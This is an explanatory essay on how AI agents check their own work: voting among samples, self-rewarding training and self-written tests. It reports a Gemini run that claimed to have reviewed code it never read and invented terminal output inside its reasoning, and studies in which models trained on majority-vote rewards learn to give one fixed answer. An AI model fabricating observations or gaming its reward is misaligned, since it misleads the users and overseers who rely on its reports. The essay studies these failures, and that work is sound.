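Surge AI gave three models the same bug to fix in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. Astropy did not apply the user's chosen number format when it wrote a table as a web page. The correct fix added two lines.

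Gemini 2.5 Pro quickly found the right file and printed it. The file was too long, so the terminal showed only its beginning and end, with a warning that a large part had been omitted. The omitted part included the start of the class that writes the table (a class is a template from which a program builds objects). Gemini did not print the rest, but it wrote that it had reviewed the code and that the class was based on another class, BaseWriter, which does not exist.

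Over the next few turns, Gemini claimed that BaseWriter had a method for formatting columns and then wrote out the method's code as though it had read it. It did try to open the file where it expected to find the class, but the terminal again cut out all the relevant code. Gemini then based its fix on a call in the code it had invented. To find the line it wanted to change, it wrote terminal commands inside its reasoning and made up their output, which put the line at 365, 364 and 362 when it was actually at 440.

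When Gemini finally used the real terminal, it got the right line numbers. It wrote that it had misunderstood the file, but kept the same fix. The fix failed with an error showing that a function didn't accept the input Gemini gave it. Gemini wrote that the object it was using might be "not what I think it is", but went back to adjusting the patch. It spent many of the remaining turns on indentation errors, while repeating that the core logic of its fix was sound. It gave up after 39 turns and 693 modified lines.

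Gemini had outside evidence at four points at least: the two incomplete printouts, the real line numbers and the error from the function. It used this evidence to fix details of its plan but never questioned whether "BaseWriter", the class the plan depended on, existed. A search for the name would have shown that it didn't. Gemini endorsed its own output most plainly when it made up terminal replies and treated them as observations.

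Claude Sonnet 4 also guessed wrongly about how the classes were related, but it went back to the code when its program crashed and found the fix. GPT-5 noticed the gap in the printout and read the missing part before changing anything. Three runs on one bug are too few to tell how common each outcome is.

Ignored evidence seems to be common in runs that fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it, so agents disregarded usable evidence in about 63% of the failures. The rate across all runs is probably lower, because the sample excluded successful runs, and an agent that acts on such evidence is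 more likely to succeed.

### Wrong turns in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning may protect a model from mistakes in earlier turns, but it can also contain new ones. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to hard mathematics problems by four open reasoning models. In 89% of them, the model had made a wrong assumption that it never corrected, even if it later checked its work or tried another approach. The share was 93% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest. These figures don't measure how often models correct wrong assumptions, because the sample excludes cases where a model did so and reached the right answer.

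To measure escape, Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning at a chosen point and had the model continue from there many times. The table shows how often these continuations reached the right answer.

| Model size (parameters) | Cut at the wrong assumption | Cut at a later self-check | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 billion | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

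Removing the wrong assumption worked better than giving the model another chance to check it. For the 20-billion-parameter model, removal more than doubled the success rate, but more than four in five of the new attempts still failed. Leaving the assumption in place evidently makes recovery harder, but on problems this difficult the model often goes wrong again without it.

Chen and colleagues then trained a small model to predict where a trap begins and how likely the reasoning is to escape unaided. Their system restarts the reasoning only when escape looks unlikely. Across five benchmarks, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 64.5% to 69.1%, with smaller gains for the 4- and 20-billion-parameter models. The largest model's accuracy fell slightly, from 80.6% to 79.2%, perhaps because the restarts threw away reasoning that was nearly right.

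Restarting at every suspected trap can be worse than never restarting. On four of the benchmarks, the 20-billion-parameter model averaged 69.1% accuracy with this approach, compared with 71.5% for ordinary sampling and 73.9% for the selective system.

Agents may avoid some of these failures by looking ahead before committing to a step. In the planning tasks in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that evaluated possible future steps consistently recovered, wherever the first error occurred.

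### How often agents recover

Agents repair many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), agents recovered unaided from 725 of 1,403 errors. The rate was 55% in desktop and browser tasks, where recovery typically took two steps, and 33% in a separate set of web tasks. Newer models may be better at recovering. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44%.

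Recovering from an early mistake may help an agent recover from later ones of the same type. After agents had recovered from one error, they recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 48% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Alternatively, the types of error that agents had already fixed once could just be easier to fix.

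Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, but only 18% when they recovered from some and 21% when they recovered from none. This suggests that the simple formula is more useful if e stands for the rate of errors that the agent never repairs. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps and repairs half of them, its chance of ending 100 steps with no unrepaired mistake is about 61%, not 37%. Self-conditioning would then lower that chance by raising the error rate or by making repairs less likely.

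How well agents repair mistakes also depends on what the history contains. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had saved a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue. They then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over and measured what share of the next few unfinished or incorrect entries ended up right. A truthful note about the mistake, with the correct value, raised that share to 66%, from 51% with an uninformative note. When the researchers instead left the wrong value in the plan but rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct one, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

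An error-free history helped in the running-total task because nothing outside the conversation depended on the old answers. In an agent's work, files and databases often depend on earlier output, and a cleaned-up summary can leave out the fact the agent needs to repair them.

The evidence that early mistakes make later ones more likely is strongest when a model answers without reasoning after a long series of its own wrong answers, or when an agent builds on an assumption it never checks. It is weakest when the model works out each step afresh or something catches errors as they occur. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a system completed more than a million steps of a puzzle without a mistake by sampling at least three answers at each step and voting on them. A system that didn't correct its errors would need an error rate below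 one in a million per step to have an even chance of doing the same. However, the puzzle's steps were small and well defined, and voting can't remove mistakes that most of the samples share.

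## Does agreement among a model's own answers show that they are right?

The puzzle system used voting among a model's own answers to complete a million steps, but the method is older than today's agents. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The user asks a model to reason through a problem, samples several answers at random instead of taking only the most likely one, and keeps the most common final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early large model from Google, from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

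Picking the most common answer works well when there is one right answer and many ways to go wrong. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and its mistakes spread evenly over 14 wrong answers, 5% each. In 40 samples, the right answer gets about 12 votes and each wrong one about 2. The vote almost always picks the right answer, even though most samples are wrong.

Agreement among a model's answers shows that the model would probably give the same answer again. It is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that the model's errors would have differed from one another. If the model tends to make the same mistake each time, its answers can agree and still be wrong.

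### Fifteen votes from one model

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, so any two wrong answers to the same question agree. On 80% of the questions, each sampled answer is right with probability 0.9. On the other 20%, the model has learned something false, and each sampled answer is right with probability 0.1. A single sampled answer is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time.

The majority of fifteen samples is right on only 80% of the questions, because it is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second. A team that knows only this 74% average might treat the samples as independent and expect the majority to be right about 98% of the time. Voting still improves accuracy, but by a quarter of what the team would expect.

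The size of the majority doesn't help identify wrong answers either, because the model's preferred answer gets an average of 13.5 votes out of 15 on both kinds of question. The table shows how likely an answer is to be right when every sample agrees on it.

| Samples, all in agreement | Probability right if the samples were independent | Probability right in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
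| 2 | 89% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 80% |
| 15 | above 99.9999% | 80% |

The second sample is worth having, because it helps to rule out a one-off slip. After the third, further agreement adds almost nothing.

All fifteen samples in this example come from the same model and share its errors, even though none was copied from another. The same would be true of repeated answers about scandate.

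*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. On the remaining questions, extra samples lower the chance that the vote is right. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a single sample has a 40% chance of being right, but a majority vote over fifteen samples has a 21% chance.

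Another way to express the problem is to ask how many independent votes the samples are worth. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two samples, n samples count as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws lessons from a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the case of ρ = 0.3, where eight attempts count as 2.6 votes. In the yes-or-no example, ρ is about 0.53, so fifteen samples count as 1.8 votes. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.9. (These figures describe how tightly the share of votes settles around its average, so they don't translate directly into accuracy.)

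*Model Capability Dominates* reports that giving each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, didn't reduce the correlation between voters. It also reports that using a more capable model mattered much more.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same mistake. They recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, then sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if at least one differed.

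Nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answered science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. So as models grow, a larger share of their remaining errors are ones that voting can't remove.

Those models are now old and answered without extended reasoning, but reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers drawn at random were more likely to match when reasoning was on. So even where reasoning reduces a model's errors, a vote among its answers is less likely to expose those that remain.

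Semantic entropy, one of the error detectors that rely on agreement, draws several answers, groups them by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of error. Tan and colleagues tested it on correct answers mixed with one kind of error at a time. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

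Part of that result follows from the definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if every sample agrees, so a detector that relies on disagreement can't catch it. Correct answers don't have to meet that condition, and samples disagree for some of them, which explains the scores below 0.5. But a method that doesn't use agreement was also less accurate on self-consistent errors. When the researchers asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true", AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.85 for inconsistent errors and between 0.53 and 0.75 for self-consistent ones.

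Disagreement among a model's answers is therefore much stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. A harness could reasonably look something up when the answers differ, but it shouldn't skip the lookup just because they match. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence doesn't change this. Althoubi compared such schemes with plain voting in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none was reliably better.

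Tan and colleagues use a second model to help detect these errors. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier learns to predict from the second model's internal activations whether the answer is wrong. The researchers combine this prediction with one based on the first model's activations. On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. When the classifiers were tested on a different set of questions from the one they were trained on, it raised the average from 0.75 to 0.83.

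The second model helps because its stable errors are often different. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B made the same error just as consistently only 9.6% of the time. However, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models failing a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This method also requires outside evidence in advance, because the classifiers are trained on answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

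Some researchers use "self-consistency" in another sense, to mean that a model's answers to different questions don't contradict each other. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models about relations between members of a set, such as which of two people was born first or which of two cities lay further east, and checked whether each model's answers were compatible. Every model gave some contradictory answers. In a family tree, DeepSeek-R1 made the same person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

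Checking a model's answers for consistency can prove that something is wrong, since two contradictory answers can't both be true, but it can't prove that any answer is right. In the paper's example, a model could describe a perfectly coherent world in which every country is at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

### When the majority answer becomes the reward

If developers train a model on its own majority answers, a wrong majority affects the model itself as well as the question at hand.

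In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics, the reward usually comes from an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the key with a vote, in a method they call test-time reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
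2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Each answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model using 32 of the 64 answers.
5. The adjusted model answers again, and its new votes determine the next rewards.

The last step completes a self-endorsement loop. The model's earlier output sets the standard for judging its later output, and the adjustment makes the later output more likely to meet that standard.

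Even so, accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult competition for school students. Its average across four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it did slightly worse on graduate-level science questions. After training, the model's single answers were also more accurate than the original model's majority votes, so it had done more than learn to reproduce those votes. Mehrish (2026), in *CoRE*, measured an average gain of 20.4 points from the same kind of training across 42 pairings of model and benchmark.

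The gains shrink as questions get harder. On a set of mathematics problems with five difficulty levels, a smaller Qwen model improved from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that the share of questions on which the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

The method works on AIME 2024 even though the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit". Suppose that 10 of the 64 answers agree on a wrong number, 3 are right and the other 51 are scattered among other wrong numbers. The program wrongly rewards the 10 and wrongly gives the 3 a reward of zero, but it correctly gives the 51 a reward of zero. About 80% of the rewards are therefore correct, even though the majority answer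 is wrong. On AIME 2024, 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training.

That percentage makes the rewards look better than they are, because in the example every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. The rewards also carry unequal weight, because Zuo and colleagues trained with GRPO, which subtracts the question's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If f is the fraction of answers rewarded, each rewarded answer gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f), and each of the others gets −√(f/(1 − f)). In the example, those weights are 2.3 and −0.43, so each copy of the wrong answer counts more than five times as much as each answer that was correctly given no reward.

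*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) identifies this problem and rewards the leading answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. This protects against weak majorities, but a wrong answer that the model gives consistently easily meets both conditions.

Lucky hits, like voting, depend on wrong answers differing from one another. If 58 of the 64 answers had agreed on the same wrong number, at least 58 of the rewards would have been wrong. Training makes such agreement more likely over time because it raises the share of whichever answer is most common.

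### From early gains to collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B model with majority-vote rewards on larger sets of problems and tested it on problems outside those sets. On two of the three sets, its peak accuracy essentially matched that of a model trained with an answer key.

On the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 difficult problems, the self-trained model at first kept up with the model trained with the answer key. It peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then got much worse, while the other model kept improving. The self-trained model's reward rose sharply just as its accuracy fell. The researchers found that its output was a string of essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

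The optimization itself worked. The reward depends only on agreement, so a model can earn the maximum by giving the same answer to every question. Early in training, solving problems was a good way to make answers agree, but the model later learned to give one fixed answer, which was easier.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a follow-up by some of the researchers behind TTRL, describe the process mathematically. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If a round of training ran to completion, then

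new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

This has the same form as the rule for updating on a passed check, with e^(1/β) in place of the likelihood ratio. But e^(1/β) is a training setting, so it is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. In practice, each round moves the model only part of the way, but an answer's probability still approaches 1 as long as it remains the majority answer.

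He et al. tried five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence. With all five, accuracy rose and then fell, but the failures looked different. A reward for the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewards for low uncertainty at each token led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found for majority voting, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

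They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, it became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

Average scores can hide this kind of damage. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while training three small models. Overall, the models could solve 44.5% of the problems before training, learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch, and got worse at 21.6%.

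The risk depended heavily on the model. On one set of 500 problems, Llama 3.2 3B got worse at 53.8% of them, while Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8%. A team tracking only average accuracy would have missed Llama's losses, because its average on that set rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Its gains on the other problems must have outweighed the losses.

For the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer initially won about 58% of the votes but almost never won by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend intervening early, while the leading answer still changes from step to step. Their method gives less weight to unstable majorities and a small reward to common minority answers. All three models had higher average accuracy with this method than with ordinary majority-vote training. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, averaged 45.5% instead of 42.3%.

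Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove that encouraging variety in a model's answers, without favouring any particular answer, does not change how those answers rank by probability. A correct minority answer may therefore still appear among the samples, where an outside check could find it, but it won't overtake a wrong majority. In their experiment on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right but lowered the chance that a given sample was right.

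Drawing more samples removes only part of the error in a majority vote. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split that error into two parts. The first comes from chance in sampling and shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. The second is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong, which doesn't shrink at all. They argue that without outside evidence, nobody can generally tell which questions those are.

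### What keeps the loop from running away

Training on a small set of questions seems to offer some protection against collapse. He and colleagues trained a model on random sets of problems of different sizes and found no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorize its most frequent answers to a few questions without changing much else.

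They then chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. Training still improved accuracy on two separate sets of competition problems. This is the best evidence that rewarding wrong answers needn't ruin a model. But the model became increasingly certain of its wrong answers to the 32 problems, so the improvement doesn't show that it learned anything true about them. Training appears to make a model more decisive in general, which helps when its first preference is right. He and colleagues also cite earlier work that attributes some of the early gains to learning the expected answer format.

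The protection has limits. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two small models collapsed on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, under all four training methods tested. The models started with accuracies of 0.8% and 0.3%, so they had almost no right answers to reinforce.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three other remedies on DAPO. In one, they took all the majority answers from the original model before training and never updated them. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was comparable to what the ordinary method reached before it collapsed. The fixed answers contain just as many of the original model's mistakes, but the model can no longer earn more reward by shifting the majority towards an easy answer.

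Training on only the easiest third of the problems also held off collapse, presumably because the majority answer was more often right. The third remedy was to stop training at the peak, which the researchers could find by checking the model's answers to just 1% of the problems against an answer key. Of the three remedies, only this one necessarily uses outside evidence.

A related worry is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output, rather than on rewards, lose variety and accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues list several proposed remedies. One comes from *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024), which argues that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. Shafayat and colleagues leave open how far such findings apply to reinforcement learning. Adding real text doesn't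 correct a majority-vote reward, because the model would still be rewarded for agreement.

The same concern applies to self-rewarding training more broadly, including systems in which a model grades its own open-ended answers and learns from the grades. Training a separate checker doesn't necessarily help. *TRUER* (2026) warns that a checker trained on majority answers can learn the majority's mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, adds that several such failures can stay hidden while the internal reward keeps rising.

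He and colleagues expect more from tasks where checking is much easier than solving. They trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. Each model judged its own solutions, and those judgments were used as its rewards.

The model's judgments of its own answers first became less accurate, as it learned to exploit its own checks, and then recovered. Its true success rate kept rising. The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. A model trained to follow them improved with either of two checking prompts, from above 60% accuracy to above 80%. The version without that training improved with only one of the prompts.

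## How often do an agent's own tests catch its own mistakes?

A coding agent can check its work by running the program instead of relying only on its own opinion. It often does this with self-generated tests, which are checks it writes for its own work. A typical test runs the program on some input and compares the output with an expected value. The agent chooses both the input and the expected value, although the result may look like outside evidence because the computer does the comparing.

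Suppose a developer asks for a function that turns a page range such as "3-5" into a list of pages, and specifies that a range includes its last page. The agent misreads this and assumes that a range stops before its last number, as in Python, so its function returns pages 3 and 4. It then writes a test that expects pages 3 and 4. The test passes because the code and the expected value come from the same misreading.

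The same test would catch other mistakes. If a typo made the function return only page 3, the output wouldn't match the expected value. If the code tried to do arithmetic with "5" while it was still text, the program would stop with a type error. A self-generated test can therefore show that the code doesn't do what the agent intended, but not that the agent intended the wrong thing. For that, the agent needs an expected value from elsewhere, such as a test the developer wrote or the output of an existing program that already handles page ranges.

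Some checks don't need the agent to supply an expected value. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler checks proofs. The compiler rejected the agent's first attempt and identified a step where two expressions didn't match. The agent replaced the step, and the second attempt compiled. The compiler applies the same rules whatever the agent believes, so the agent couldn't have passed by repeating its mistake. The task also supplied the statement to prove. If the agent had written the statement itself, the compiler could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement.

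### Where the expected value comes from

An agent can get a test's expected value wrong in two ways. It may misread the task the same way in both the code and the test, or it may look at its finished code and assume that the code's behavior is correct.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much finished code affects the tests a model writes. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, wrote solutions to short Python problems. The researchers kept the programs that ran but gave wrong answers, and had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

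Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. They discarded any program that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and for each problem kept the faulty program that failed the fewest. But the result suggests that writing tests first, or in a separate session, solves only part of the problem. If 90% of correct programs passed each set of tests, passing the later tests would multiply the odds that a program was correct by 1.05, and passing the earlier ones would multiply them by 1.2, so neither result would be much evidence against faults of this kind.

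Tests that record what the code already does are still useful if the code is right, because they will fail when a later edit changes its behaviour. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), which covers 11 models, found that common measures of test quality can be informative for this purpose, as long as one can reasonably assume the original code has no bugs. An agent can't assume this about code it has just written.

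Better information about the task helps much more than additional tests. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, gave Claude models short requests for small Python functions, such as one that parses Roman numerals. The requests left out many details about unusual or invalid input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without using the code as a guide to the expected values. In one version, it saw only the request and an instruction to cover edge cases. In the other, it also saw a full list of rules for the function and wrote one test for each rule. The model that wrote the code then repaired it based on the failed tests.

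With the rules, the final code was correct 38 percentage points more often. Doubling the number of tests without the rules barely helped. The researchers also separated the content of the rules from their format:

| What the test writer received | Faulty programs detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request and an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 |
| The request and the rules as an ordinary paragraph | 27 |
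| The request and the rules as a checklist, with one test for each | 30 |

The rules contained requirements that neither the code model nor the other test writer had seen, so the experiment mostly measures the value of outside evidence. When Haeri and Ghelichi used well-specified algorithmic problems instead, the rules made no difference. The specification for the page range was already complete, so the agent would need to work out the expected value again from the developer's words more than it would need new information.

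### What agents catch in practice

Luo and colleagues measured how often agents detect errors in longer tasks. They ran agents built on ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each agent attempted each task three times.

An agent's final result can't show whether its checks worked, because the agent may have changed its solution after checking it. The researchers therefore reconstructed the solution as it stood before the check:

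1. Three language models read the record of each run and identified the first point at which the agent had a complete solution.
2. They also judged whether the agent then checked it, and whether the output of those checks revealed an error.
3. The researchers repeated the agent's commands in a new copy of the environment, stopping at the first complete solution.
4. They ran the benchmark's official grader on that solution and compared the grader's verdict with the outcome of the agent's checks.

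Agents checked their first complete solution 99.53% of the time, although the harness included no instruction to do so. The checks revealed an error in 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed these checks were correct.

These figures are averages across the ten models. They show how much evidence a typical self-check provides. Right solutions passed 90.25% of the time. Wrong ones passed about 38.57% of the time, which is what remains after the 61.43% that agents detected, if the few checks with no usable result are ignored. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that a solution was right by

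0.9025 ÷ 0.3857 ≈ 2.3

This is almost the same as the ratio of 2.25 in the earlier worked example, but the drafts there were right 70% of the time, while the agents' first solutions were right only 31.93% of the time. Their starting odds were 0.47 to 1, and a pass raised them to 1.10 to 1, or a probability of about 52%. The small difference from the reported 51.52% comes from combining averages from different models.

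A reported error was stronger evidence than a pass, multiplying the odds that a solution was wrong by 0.6143 ÷ 0.0975, or about 6.3. With the same starting accuracy, that raises the probability that the solution is wrong from 68% to 93%. An agent should take its own failed check seriously, but a pass on tasks this hard raises the chance that the solution is correct to only about 50%.

The models differed widely. The table shows five of the ten.

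| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Passing solutions that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 76% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

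The weakest model detected a larger share of its errors than the strongest ones did. Passing the model's own tests multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by about 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, but by only 1.8 for GPT-5.5. This fits Li's hypothesis that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder for it to detect. GPT-5.5's passing solutions were still correct more than twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B's, because far more of its solutions were correct to begin with.

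Stronger models were much better at repairing their errors. Across the ten models, repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. Some correlation is expected, because repairs count towards final accuracy and a model that is good at solving tasks tends to be good at repair too. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that teaching an agent to repair its errors would bring it up to the level of the best models.

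The labelling probably makes the checks look better than they were, because an error counted as detected if a command's output visibly contradicted the task, even when the agent didn't notice at first. Confirming that a file existed also counted as a check, so some of the passes involved very little testing. On 20 runs that people had labelled, each of the three judging models got all the relevant labels right in between 77% and 87% of cases.

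### Work after the first solution

Checking and revising still helped a lot. On average, final solutions were right 25.4 percentage points more often than first complete solutions, and every model improved by at least 14 points.

Repairs of errors found in the first round of checks account for only about 18.5 points of this gain, an average calculated by multiplying each model's share of wrong first solutions by its detection and repair rates. The remaining 7 or so points presumably came mostly from wrong solutions that passed at first. The judges labelled only the first round of checks, up to the first repair, so an agent could still improve a passing solution or find its error later. The 38.57% of wrong solutions that passed therefore presumably includes some that agents later corrected.

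Errors that agents don't correct can affect later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents on chains of 20 software requests based on the histories of real projects. Each request began in a new session, with the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests graded every submission, but the agents never saw the results. The agents completed about 95% of the requests when they worked on each separately, but only 51% of the full chains.

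The agents usually submitted their work once it passed their own tests, but passing barely lowered the chance that it was wrong. Many of the mistakes were in things the agent hadn't thought to test. In nearly half of the failed chains, the first failure was a change that broke something that already worked, usually a feature the same agent had added earlier. For example, GPT-5.6 had to change code it had written for an earlier request. It saw that the code was new, concluded there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and broke two of the hidden tests for that request. Testing only the new feature wouldn't have revealed this.

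A mistake also made the next request harder. For three of the models, Cuadron and Gupta compared attempts at the same request starting from the agent's own faulty code and from the human developers' code. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher with the faulty code. When the agents started from their own correct code, they did nearly as well as with the developers' code, so the problem was mainly the mistakes, not the agents' programming style.

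Outside evidence helped even when it gave little detail. Without any message, the agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests at the next request, depending on the model. A single message that verification had failed raised this to 28% to 60%. Starting a new session on the same code without the message didn't help. The agents evidently could repair many of these mistakes, but they needed a reason to look for them. More specific feedback took fewer rounds. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once achieved as much as about three rounds of repeating that something was wrong.

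### When the test is wrong and the code is right

A wrong expected value can also make correct code fail. The agent must then decide whether to change the code or the test, and if it trusts the test, it may break a working program.

How often a reported error is a false alarm depends on how good the code was. In Luo and colleagues' data, a reported error multiplied the odds of a fault by 6.3. If 95% of an agent's programs were correct, the same ratio would raise the probability of a fault from 5% to only 25%, so three out of four reported errors would be false alarms.

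In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had models from 2024 each write a program and ten tests from the same problem description, run the program, and revise it if a test failed. On HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of fairly simple Python problems, all the expected values were right in only 44% to 59% of the test suites. About 90% of GPT-4o's individual expected values on HumanEval were right, but one wrong value in a suite of ten is enough to reject a correct program.

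Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 94.5% of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt. After two rounds of revision based on the details of its own failed tests, it solved only 87.2%. When it used the benchmark's tests instead, it improved to 97.6%. The drop therefore came mainly from misleading results from its own tests rather than from an inability to revise code.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, more of the first attempts were wrong, so a failed test was more likely to mean the program had a real error. GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when it was told only that its program had failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score still fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when it was given the test details, which included wrong expected values it had written itself.

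Chen and colleagues also tried showing the models how a program's variables changed as it ran, without an expected output or a verdict, so the models had to find mistakes by comparing the program's behaviour with the task. This produced small gains and avoided the large losses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final scores were 93.9% on HumanEval and 56.4% on LiveCodeBench. The method removes the wrong expected value from the evidence, but it doesn't correct a misreading of the task, which would make pages 3 and 4 look right at every step.

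Newer models probably write better tests, but those tests are still sometimes wrong. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, the tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote without the full rules rejected 33% of the correct programs, while those it wrote with the rules rejected none.

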